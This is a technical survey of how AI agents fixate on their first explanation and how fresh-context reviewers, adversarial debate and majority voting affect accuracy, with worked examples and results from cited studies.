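# Fresh-context reviewers and adversarial critics for breaking fixation in AI agents

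## How an AI agent gets stuck on its first explanation, and what a reviewer can change

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as running a command or a database query, reads the result and chooses again. Fixation is an agent's failure to revise an explanation or plan despite evidence against it. One cause is anchoring, the influence of early information on later judgements. To counter fixation, some designers pass the work to a fresh-context reviewer, a copy of a model that judges the work without seeing the history behind it. Others instruct an adversarial critic to look for evidence against the agent's hypothesis, or clear the agent's working text and restart it. These methods all require extra computation, and a reviewer may make the same mistake as the agent.

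Suppose an online shop stops taking payments at midnight and an operations agent has to find out why. The cause is an expired certificate, which the payment service uses to prove its identity to its database. The database refuses every connection, the service holds the unpaid orders in memory while it retries, and at 00:06 a monitor raises an alert for high memory use. The agent reads the alert first and writes down that the service has run out of memory. Then it opens the logs and sees that the service restarted at 00:09, which fits this explanation. It attributes the tripled response times to memory pressure, and a run of failed database connections starting at 00:00 to the service being overloaded. The agent doubles the memory limit, and when payments still fail, it concludes that the limit must go higher.

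Most of those log lines fit both explanations about equally well. By Bayes' rule, an observation should shift the odds between two hypotheses only by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A restart is about equally likely under either explanation, so its ratio is near 1 and it should barely change the odds. The connection failures do help distinguish the explanations, because they began before memory use started to climb, but the agent read that log line and explained it away.

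### The agent loop

A language model carries only text from one step to the next. It can draw only on its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. The context includes the instructions, the tool results, and the agent's own earlier reasoning and actions. At each step, a surrounding program called the framework or harness sends the context to the model, runs the action specified in the model's output, and adds both the output and the action's result to the context for the next step.

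Let θ be the model's weights and cₜ the context at step t. The model samples its output aₜ from the distribution p_θ(a | cₜ), the tool returns an observation oₜ, and appending aₜ and then oₜ to cₜ gives the next context, cₜ₊₁. The agent's sentence about memory is part of a₁, so it appears alongside the logs in c₂ and every later context, and only its wording marks it as a guess.

An instance is one running copy of a model. Instances of the same model share weights, but each has its own context. Commercial products make it easy to start a second instance. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes "subagents", helpers that each work in a separate context and return a summary to the main conversation. By default, a user-defined subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it, so it has the same weights but a new context. That context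 includes the main agent's request, which can contain the first explanation. If the request is "find out why the payment service is running out of memory", the subagent starts with the explanation that memory is the problem.

### Evidence from fault diagnosis

Fault diagnosis is a convenient task for studying fixation because an experimenter who injects a fault knows the right answer. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of reasoning errors. They ran 48,000 simulated failures of two cloud applications, using six open-weight models with 3 to 104 billion parameters. Each failure had a single cause. The model received alerts and had to rank three hypotheses, each naming a faulty component, a type of fault and the path by which the fault spread.

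The researchers compared three ways of working. In the single-pass version, the model saw everything at once and answered. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and tool calls, and in Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan and adjusted it along the way. Accuracy was low throughout. The best configuration had the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases on the smaller application and about 9% on the larger.

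The team studied 170 outputs and identified 16 types of reasoning failure. GPT-5, which was not one of the models tested, then labelled 3,073 of the reasoning records. Two team members checked 30 of the labelled records, with an agreement of 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

Two entries in the taxonomy, anchoring and failure to update belief, matter for fixation. Anchoring means that a model settles early on one hypothesis and does not list or explore plausible alternatives. The judge had to mark it when a model offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. In the taxonomy's example, a model fixes on "high memory usage" and never considers the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts. Failure to update belief means that a model keeps a claim after a later tool result has contradicted it. This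 is fixation in the strict sense, and anchoring can lead to it.

| Share of records with the failure | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Failure to update belief | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |

Between a fifth and a quarter of the ReAct diagnoses involved premature commitment, and weak evidence was a far more common fault. The first row doesn't establish that working in a loop makes models anchor, because the judge could mark anchoring only where the model had an opportunity to explore. A model that answers in one pass has few such opportunities and receives no later evidence to ignore.

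However, anchoring was among the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Riddell and colleagues compared the chance of a correct diagnosis with and without each failure. For four failures (anchoring, failure to update belief, repetition without progress, and arbitrary selection of evidence), the chance of being right about the component, the fault type or both was at least 15 percentage points lower when the failure was present, and at least 45% lower in relative terms. For example, if 40% of records without anchoring had a correct diagnosis, at most 22% of records with it would.

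There are two reasons to be cautious about this correlation. A hard case may produce both a narrow search and a wrong answer without one causing the other. The judge was also given the correct diagnosis. It was instructed not to mark a failure merely because the model's diagnosis was wrong, but having the correct one may still have biased it toward rating the reasoning as narrow. The team recommends critique mechanisms and a wider early search but tested neither.

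The models in that study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but stronger ones still show the pattern. In *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to locate the code responsible for 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, covered 86% of the files that held the cause but only 73% of the specific blocks of code. In the agents' records, the researchers found a recurring failure they call tunnel vision, in which an agent commits early to a plausible local explanation and rarely recovers if its first search area misses the cause. They describe how this failure arises but don't show how much of the shortfall it explains.

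Other benchmarks report the same habit. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that inspect one abnormal service, adopt a plausible hypothesis and stop before checking the alternatives, though it doesn't estimate how common this is. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents had to diagnose and repair live systems, and some scenarios contained several simultaneous faults. In those scenarios, agents built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tended to draw partial conclusions, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found one real fault.

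People also get stuck on their first explanation. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen, 2018) reanalysed a simulator study in which five crews of licensed nuclear operators faced situations their written procedures did not cover, and found evidence of confirmation bias.

### Three sources of a persistent error

An agent may hold on to a wrong diagnosis because of the history in its context, because it treats the diagnosis as its own work, or because its trained weights incline it toward that diagnosis. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and most experiments on reviewers vary more than one cause at a time.

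The effect of history is the easiest to isolate. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model tried the problems both with a clean context and with a wrong draft solution that it was told to check before answering. The drafts typically lowered performance by 10 to 20%. On one set of competition problems, OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%. The stronger GPT-5 fell only from 88.8% to 88.1% on that set, but lost about six points on another.

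The errors also resembled the draft's errors in structure. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the researchers wrote each solution as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to it than answers written from a clean start. Most of the problem remained even after an explicit warning that the draft was incorrect. The effect also didn't depend on a model having written the draft itself, since the drafts for each task came from three of the open-weight models and most of the models under test were reading another model's mistakes.

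Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of the problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total over many turns, then inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more it made afterwards, and larger models were no less susceptible. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were unaffected. Cheng and colleagues did find drag in reasoning models, most likely because the errors were of a different kind. A wrong draft gives the model a whole line of argument to follow, while a wrong total is only a number. An agent's mistaken diagnosis is much more like the draft. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also cites the running-total result alongside a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover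 after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

Ownership may bias a review separately from history. The same text can appear in a model's context as its own earlier turn or as a document from someone else. If the model is more lenient towards its own turns, its review will be biased even when it has all the facts. To test this, an experimenter must hold the text constant and vary only its apparent author. Liang and colleagues describe a "degeneration of thought", in which a model that is confident in an answer stops producing new ideas through self-reflection. This could come from ownership or from history.

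Clearing an agent's context does not change the model's weights, so it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. If a model does not know that a payment service may hold failed orders in memory, it will blame memory each time it starts afresh. Riddell and colleagues found that errors of domain knowledge, such as blaming the component that reported a symptom, varied little between models or between ways of working. They attribute these errors to a lack of grounding in the field, and a reviewer model with the same gap would not help.

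Running an agent several times on the same problem gives a rough way to tell whether it failed by chance or would fail consistently. Jiang and colleagues ran each agent three times on every bug, and even a leading configuration gave noticeably different results from run to run on 19% of them. On those bugs, the path of the investigation affects the outcome, so a restart could help. When every fresh run fails in the same way, the fault lies in the model's weights or in the evidence it was given. *Contextual Drag* used only problems of the first kind, which its draft-writing models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

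The framework also affects how an agent fails, because it decides what enters the context and when. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 diagnoses of faults in a cloud application and found that the mix of failures varied less between models in the same framework than between frameworks. They then added one component to ground the agent's claims in evidence and another to verify its diagnosis. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all the configurations they tested. This is good evidence that checks can help, but the design does not show whether the gains came from a new point of view or from better use of the data.

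The table lists what each remedy changes. A cross-family reviewer uses a model from a different developer or model line than the agent's.

| Remedy | History in the context | Treating the work as its own | Weights and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review in the same context | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Fresh instance of the same model | Removed, except what the request carries over | Reduced, if the work arrives as someone else's | Unchanged |
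| Cross-family reviewer in a fresh context | Removed, except what the request carries over | Reduced, for the same reason | Changed, though training data may overlap |
| Adversarial role | Unchanged, unless the critic also starts fresh | Opposed by instruction | Unchanged |
| Context reset | Removed, except the handoff note | Reduced, unless the note presents the work as the agent's own | Unchanged |
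| New outside evidence | Extended | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Self-review in the same context changes nothing in any column, which fits the finding that models rarely correct their own reasoning unaided. New evidence helps by adding information the model could not have produced by thinking longer, such as a test result or the certificate's expiry date. But it does not remove a source of error, and a fixated agent may still explain it away.

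### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer can spot an error without the agent ever escaping it. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly declared the draft wrong, two models recovered most or all of their clean-start accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its own. Five measures keep these stages apart:

- Errors caught: the share of wrong work that the reviewer rejects.
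- False rejections: the share of correct work that the reviewer rejects.
- Uptake: how often the agent changes its work in response to a critique.
- Repairs: cases in which wrong work becomes right after review.
- Damage: cases in which right work becomes wrong after review.

Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right. A reviewer catches 6 of the 10 errors and falsely rejects 9 of the 90 correct diagnoses. The agent revises its answer after 12 of these 15 rejections. Three wrong diagnoses become right and five right ones become wrong, so the agent ends with 88 correct, two fewer than without the reviewer.

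More generally, if an agent's accuracy before review is a, and the reviewer repairs a share r of its wrong answers and damages a share d of its right ones, its accuracy after review is a + (1 − a)r − ad. This is higher than a only when r/d is greater than a/(1 − a). For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the repair rate must be more than nine times the damage rate, and in the example it is only 5.4 times. At the same two rates, the reviewer would raise the accuracy of an agent that is right half the time to about 62%.

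## Debate between model instances as a remedy for "degeneration of thought"

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) proposed debate as a remedy for a form of fixation called "degeneration of thought", which they define as a confident model's inability to find new ideas through reflection. During reflection, the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer in the same context until it accepts the answer.

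To measure degeneration of thought, Liang and colleagues forced two procedures to run for five rounds. In one, a model reflected on its own answer, and in the other, two instances debated. The researchers compared each round with the previous one by hand, scoring 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement, and averaged the scores over many runs. Disagreement was low under self-reflection, and they concluded that the model was sticking to its first, incorrect answers.

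The measure counts changes of position rather than improvements, so a debate can score highly without getting closer to the truth. Debaters also disagree partly because they are instructed to, so a high score for debate is unsurprising. Although the definition refers to confidence, the experiment did not measure it.

Liang and colleagues suggest three causes of degeneration of thought: biases learned in training, resistance to change, and a lack of outside feedback. A debate between instances of one model doesn't remove the learned biases, because the instances share the same weights. It does provide feedback, but from another copy of the model.

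### How the debate runs

The standard version uses two debaters and a judge, usually all running on the same model.

1. A shared instruction introduces the question and tells the debaters that they need not fully agree, since the aim is to find the correct answer. Liang and colleagues call this attitude "tit for tat".
2. The affirmative debater gives an answer with its reasons.
3. The negative debater reads that answer. Its prompt states that it disagrees with the affirmative side and asks for its own reasons and answer.
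4. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether a correct solution has emerged. If so, the debate stops early.
5. Otherwise the debaters speak again in the same order. If three rounds pass without a decision, the judge must extract a final answer from the whole record.

After the opening answer, no instance in the debate considers the question afresh, because every debater and the judge receive the debate's history as input. Each debater's new argument is then added to that history. The judge uses the history in both of its modes, returning true or false in "discriminative" mode and an answer in "extractive" mode.

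Letting the judge end the debate early improved quality on a translation task, where most debates ended after one round. When the researchers instead fixed the number of rounds in advance, quality was highest after the first round, but still lower than with early stopping.

### The rolling circles

In one test question, circle A has one third the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B without slipping until it returns to its starting point. How many times does A turn?

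The correct answer is 4, but it is easy to answer 3 because B's circumference (6πr, where r is A's radius) is three times A's (2πr). People make this mistake too. Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* recounts how the puzzle appeared in 1982 on the SAT, a US college admissions test. The test's writers intended 3 as the answer and left 4 out of the choices, and 300,000 exams were rescored as a result.

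A circle that rolls without slipping turns once for every 2πr its centre travels. As A rolls around B, its centre follows a circle of radius 3r + r = 4r, which has a length of 8πr, so A turns 8πr / 2πr = 4 times. On a straight track of length 6πr, it would turn three times. The extra turn comes from going around B, and A would still make it if B were tiny.

The model answered 3 when asked to reason step by step. It then reviewed its understanding of the problem, its circumference formula and its arithmetic, judged them all correct, and kept its answer. None of these checks could expose the error, because the formula and arithmetic were correct. In the debate, the negative side counted three turns from rolling and one from travelling around B, and the judge chose 4. The debaters ran on the same model, so its weights already contained the knowledge needed for the right answer.

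In another published debate, the debaters had to find Alice's average speed when she walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3. The affirmative side averaged the two speeds and got 2. The negative side wrongly objected that nobody could find the answer without knowing the distance. The affirmative side replied that the distances up and down are equal. The negative side then worked out that, for a hill of length d, the walk of 2d takes d + d/3 = 4d/3 seconds, giving 1.5 metres per second. It had first challenged the answer because it was instructed to disagree, before either debater had a good reason to doubt it.

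### Results on arithmetic and translation

Liang and colleagues collected 200 arithmetic questions of this kind, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. They ran every method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and included the stronger GPT-4 for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo alone | 26.0% |
| With self-reflection | 27.5% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 28.0% |
| With majority voting | 29.5% |
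| With debate | 37.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 51.0% |

With debate, the model answered 22 more questions correctly than it did alone, and 15 more than it did with voting. If the debate and voting scores are treated as independent, the gap between them is about 1.6 standard errors, which could plausibly be due to chance. Both methods were tested on the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more decisive. Debate also generated 2.46 times as much text as a single step-by-step answer, compared with 1.83 times for self-reflection, and later comparisons using equal compute are less favourable to debate. Switching to GPT-4 improved results more than twice as much as debate did.

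The translation task used Chinese sentences whose literal English translations are wrong. The literal meaning of one sentence is that an army "ate up" an enemy division. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the literal verb, both alone and after self-reflection, and so did GPT-4. After a debate, the translation became "Eliminate an enemy division."

Liang and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of translations that human annotators marked as conflicting with common sense. It was 29.0% with self-reflection and 24.8% with debate. Diversity, which they calculated as 100 minus a score for the overlap in wording between two translations, rose from 19.3 to 49.7. For self-reflection, they compared the model's first translation with its revised one, and for debate, the affirmative side's translation with the negative side's. A debater told to disagree will tend to word its translation differently, so much of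 the rise in diversity may reflect the prompt. The fall in bias is better evidence that debate helped, but it was only 4.2 points.

The human ratings also count against a strict reading of "degeneration of thought", in which a model can produce no new ideas by reflection. On the 200 sentences with ambiguous words, professional translators gave GPT-3.5-Turbo's translations an average of 3.14 out of 5. Self-reflection raised this to 3.43, about the same as GPT-4's 3.41, and debate raised it to 3.78.

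### Changing the opposition and the judge

Liang and colleagues varied the instruction on how far to disagree, from requiring full agreement to requiring disagreement on every point. Some opposition improved the translations of ambiguous words. But when told to disagree on every point, the debaters did so 98.8% of the time and their translations were not the best. The researchers suspect that such debates become more about winning than about finding the answer. Adding debaters lowered the average human rating from 3.69 with two to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four, apparently because the models lost track of the longer exchanges.

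*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes the opposite danger, in which disagreements between highly agreeable debaters ended too soon and accuracy fell. The best settings made debaters less agreeable overall, but did not make every debater as contrary as possible.

The quality of the debaters mattered more than that of the judge, which can't choose a good answer that neither side has offered. With GPT-3.5-Turbo in all three roles, translations averaged 3.69. Replacing the judge with Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, lowered the average to 3.47. With Vicuna debaters, the average was 3.20 under a Vicuna judge and only 3.25 under a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge.

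The judges also chose the negative side's answer more often than the affirmative side's. The count was 104 to 87, with nine ties, when GPT-3.5-Turbo filled every role, and 124 to 67 when GPT-4 did. Liang and colleagues think this pattern contributes to the gains, because the affirmative side tends to make the mistake and the negative side tends to correct it. However, the negative side also speaks last in each round, and a judge that favours the latest argument would produce the same pattern.

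When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, it chose the GPT-4 debater more often whichever side that debater took, by 136 to 52 on one side and 120 to 77 on the other. Liang and colleagues interpret this as favouritism towards the judge's own model. But GPT-4 is also the stronger model, so an impartial judge might have favoured it too. Having GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates would help separate the two explanations.

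### Opposition without a fresh context

Liang and colleagues infer that debate works because it frees the model from its first idea. Their design can't establish this, because debate differs from self-reflection in several ways at once. A second instance answers the question and is prompted to disagree, and a third instance chooses between the answers. The second instance also reads the first answer before giving its own, so it lacks a fresh context and is exposed to the influence of wrong drafts that Cheng and colleagues measured. The instruction to disagree may counter this influence, but it applies equally when the first answer is right.

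The choice of questions hides that harm. If the first debater is right 26% of the time, like GPT-3.5-Turbo alone, the break-even ratio of repair rate to damage rate is only about 0.35. Debate could then spoil right answers at more than twice the rate at which it repairs wrong ones and still raise accuracy.

Suppose the debates made 13 of the 52 right answers wrong and corrected 35 of the 148 wrong ones. The total would then be 74 correct answers, as Liang and colleagues report. At the same rates, a model that started with 180 right answers out of 200 would end with about 140.

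In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested the method on GPT-3.5 with seven sets of questions, including medical exams, science and chess. On average, the debate's final answer was less accurate than the first debater's opening answer. They attribute the drop to the second debater, which contradicts even correct answers.

They then told it to agree with the other debater a set percentage of the time. On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, raising this percentage improved accuracy by about 15%. On a larger set of medical questions, setting it to 90% moved the method from the worst of those tested to the best. On a sample of Liang and colleagues' trick questions, however, more disagreement gave better results.

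That reversal supports the idea that opposition helps when the first answer is probably wrong, but it is weak evidence of better reasoning. Smit and colleagues used only 50 of the trick questions and turned each into a choice between two suggested answers, so a debater that must reject a wrong answer gets the right one without any reasoning. Before they adjusted the level of agreement, the best version of the debate scored 52% on these questions and the best single agent scored 50%, the score expected from guessing.

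Debate also lowers newer models' accuracy on ordinary questions. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran Liang and colleagues' published code on seven text benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and science. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Single answer | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 51.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 45.3% |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3% | 57.1% |
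| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 60.1% |

A cooperative form of debate, in which three instances share their answers and revise them, beat the single answer on all five models. Exchanging arguments is therefore not harmful in itself. But when Li, Duan and colleagues examined 100 failures from the debates they ran, they found that the instances had reinforced each other's mistakes in 65. In another 17, a correct answer appeared during the debate but was not selected as the final answer.

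*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with revision by a critic that was not required to disagree, using a 7-billion-parameter model with extended reasoning switched off. Debate between an affirmative and a negative side before a judge lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on hard arithmetic, 4.4 on school science and 5.5 on programming. When the critic instead read the question and the first solution, wrote a critique and produced a new solution, accuracy rose by 6.1, 5.0 and 4.9 points on the same tests.

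So on ordinary tasks, a second look helped this model, but forced disagreement hurt it. With extended reasoning switched on, however, the reviser lowered the same model's programming score from 95.7% to 91.5%. Most of the programs were already correct, so the reviser had few errors to fix and many correct programs it could break.

### Multi-Agent Reflexion

One way to avoid attacking right answers is to use critics only after a known failure. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by modifying Reflexion. In Reflexion, an agent attempts a task, and an evaluator, such as a set of software tests, checks whether it succeeded. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and has it in context for the next attempt.

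When Ozer and colleagues reproduced Reflexion, they found that the agent's reflections often restated or justified the original mistake. In one programming task, the agent had to sum the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. The function was named "double_the_difference", and after a failed attempt the agent concluded in its reflection that it had to double the difference between the numbers. It then rewrote its program to do that.

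Multi-Agent Reflexion replaces the single reflection with a discussion:

1. A judge receives the agent's failed reasoning and asks several critics to diagnose the failure.
2. The critics read each other's diagnoses, say whether they agree and refine their own.
3. If they reach no consensus, they discuss the failure for a second and final round.
4. The judge combines the discussion into one reflection, which goes into the agent's memory for the next attempt.

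For questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the critics played a verifier, a sceptic, a logician and a creative thinker. For programming, they played a senior engineer, a test engineer and a code reviewer. The critics, the judge and the agent all ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the roles changed only the critics' instructions. The critics also read the failed attempt, so they did not have a fresh view of the problem.

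On 100 difficult questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, the agent answered 32 correctly on its own, 44 with Reflexion and 47 with Multi-Agent Reflexion. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the corresponding scores were 67.1%, 76.4% and 82.6%. With Multi-Agent Reflexion, GPT-3.5-Turbo thus scored slightly higher than GPT-4 did without reflection (81.7%). Multi-Agent Reflexion needed about three times as many model calls as Reflexion, or roughly 300 to 400 per task.

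The gain on HotPotQA over ordinary Reflexion is only three questions. The programming gain is larger, but Ozer and colleagues allowed three attempts per problem with the critics and two when they reproduced Reflexion, and the extra attempt alone could raise the score. The new method also adds more critics, different roles, a discussion and a judge all at once, so the results don't show which of these helped.

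Unlike Liang and colleagues' negative debater, the critics start work only after the evaluator has marked an answer wrong, so they have almost no chance to damage right answers if the evaluator is reliable. An agent diagnosing a live fault often has no such evaluator.

The HotPotQA evaluator can mark a correct answer as wrong because it accepts only an exact match with the stored answer, apart from small differences such as capital letters and punctuation. When asked for a brewery in Escondido, California, the agent correctly answered "Stone Brewing Co." The stored answer was "Stone Brewing", so the evaluator reported a failure and the critics tried to explain it. The agent kept searching for a different answer, and on its fifth attempt it ran out of permitted actions without giving one.

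## Does debate do better than counting votes?

A debate produces several answers to a question, which can raise accuracy even if no instance reads another's answer. In majority voting, or self-consistency, a program samples answers independently and takes the most common one. Experimenters therefore need to compare debate with voting, preferably using equal compute, before they credit a gain to debate. Debate beat voting on Liang and colleagues' trick questions, but voting has done better in most later comparisons.

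*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of debate and vote counting with equal numbers of responses. The comparison used GPT-3.5-Turbo and all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. Three instances of the model debated, so each round added three responses. A single response was correct 76.7% of the time.

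| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

A second round of debate added nothing, while three more votes added almost three points. Debate looks better than voting only if you compare three voters who each answered once with three debaters who each answered twice.

The same researchers also had models review their own answers in the same context, without outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of the mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on commonsense questions. When a program used the answer key to stop the review at the first correct answer, GPT-3.5's commonsense score rose to 89.7%. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on such a key. In another case, the review prompt contained instructions missing from the first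 prompt. When the first prompt included them, the model scored 81.8% on a constrained writing task, and a review lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Separating the votes from the conversation

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) splits debate into independent sampling and communication. Five instances of one model first answer a question separately, and counting these answers gives the majority vote. In a debate, the instances then read answers from the previous round and answer again, for two, three or five rounds, before a final count. The difference between the two counts is the contribution of communication. Voting always takes less compute, because a debate generates the same five answers and then more.

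The researchers tried three patterns of communication. In decentralised debate, every instance reads all the answers. In sparse debate, each instance reads only some of them. In centralised debate, one instance collects the answers and writes the update. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, logic, commonsense and preferences between responses.

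| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single instance | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Decentralised debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Decentralised debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Centralised debate, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Centralised debate, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |

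Voting had the highest average with both models, and some debates did worse than a single instance. However, Qwen's average depends heavily on arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two-round decentralised debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and this form of debate averaged 73.4%. With Llama, voting stays about two points ahead of the best debate even without arithmetic. It is safer to conclude that the conversation added nothing than that it generally did harm.

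Choi and colleagues found much the same with a 32-billion-parameter model on two of the benchmarks. When they gave the instances different professional roles, debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions (84.2% for decentralised debate, 82.4% for voting) but much worse on mathematics.

### Why expected belief stays the same

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues modelled each debater's belief as a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The debater draws answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then draws its answer from those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of each answer is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

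1. Let α be the weight on the right answer and A the sum of all the weights. The debater's belief in the right answer is p = α/A.
2. The debater reads n answers from the previous round, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears. If c of the n answers are right, its new belief is (α + c)/(A + n).
3. Before the answers arrive, the expected value of c is nq, where q is the average belief in the right answer among the debaters it reads.
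4. The expected new belief is therefore (Ap + nq)/(A + n). If q = p, this equals p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose a debater has a weight of 4 on the right answer and 6 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.4. If it reads five answers from debaters with the same belief, on average two will be right, and its expected new belief is (4 + 2)/(10 + 5) = 0.4. In a particular debate, the belief could rise to 0.6 if all five are right or fall to 0.27 if none are, but these changes cancel out across many debates.

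The result holds only if a debater's belief matches the average of the beliefs it reads. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition. The model also counts answers without weighing the reasons for them, so a proof counts the same as a guess. The result depends mostly on this counting rule, because debate is meant to let a good argument count for more than a bad one.

In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five instances stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But it would also stay flat if the instances did follow arguments and were misled as often as they were helped. In either case, debate introduces about as many errors as it corrects.

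Debate can improve accuracy if the updates favour correct answers. Choi and colleagues first used the answer key to lock in any correct answer an instance gave. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds of decentralised debate from 70.8% to 82.9%, but it only works when the answers are already known. They then tried two rules that used the majority answer in place of the key. Under one, an instance kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and under the other, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised the two-round average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, below the 76.9% from voting. Both would also reinforce the majority answer when it was wrong.

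### When most instances share the error

Suppose three independent instances investigate the payment failure. Each identifies the expired certificate with probability p and otherwise blames memory. The majority is right if all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. At p = 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352.

Adding voters widens the gap. With nine instances, the majority is right with probability 0.733 in the first case and 0.267 in the second. If most instances share an error, a vote will therefore tend to select it, and sampling more answers makes that more likely.

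Errors do less harm to a vote when they differ from one another. If 40% of instances identify the certificate and the rest divide evenly among three wrong causes, a large vote will almost always choose the certificate. Choi and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct vote approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, provided that the right answer is the most likely one. Fixation is a problem for voting when the same misleading clue, such as the memory alert, leads most instances to the same wrong answer.

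Neutral debate does not remove that error. If each instance starts with a 40% chance of being right and the debate ends in full agreement, the agreed answer is right 40% of the time. This is slightly better than a vote of three but no better than asking one instance. If each instance starts at 60%, the agreed answer is right 60% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the vote, because the final count no longer combines independent answers.

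Debates tend to end in agreement, whether or not the answer is right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. The debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a study of model judges assessing computer code, says in its subtitle that one round of debate "erases the disagreement that verification needs". An engineer who treats disagreement as a warning should therefore record it before the debate starts.

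### When a good argument outweighs the count

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) modelled debate differently and proved that it can beat voting. In their model, each response reflects an interpretation of the task, which they call a latent concept. A debater uses Bayes' rule to infer which interpretation best explains the responses it reads, so a more informative response has more influence.

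Suppose two instances blame memory, and each of their responses is 1.5 times as likely if memory is the cause as if the certificate is. A third points out that the database connections failed before memory use rose, and its response is five times as likely if the certificate is the cause. A vote would choose memory by two to one, but a debater who starts from even odds and reads all three responses should favour the certificate by 5/(1.5 × 1.5), or about 2.2 to 1.

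The proof needs several conditions:

- The right interpretation makes both the task and a correct answer more likely than any wrong interpretation does.
- Every debater gives the right interpretation some initial probability.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the debaters' responses are independent of one another and of the earlier debate.
- At least one first-round response fits the right interpretation better than any other. This response is the "seed" of the correction.

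A seed does not always prevail. If the third response were only twice as likely under the certificate explanation, it would still count as a seed, but the odds would be 2/2.25, slightly in favour of memory. The independence condition also excludes copying and the pull of wrong drafts that Cheng and colleagues measured. If every instance starts with the same wrong interpretation, there is no seed.

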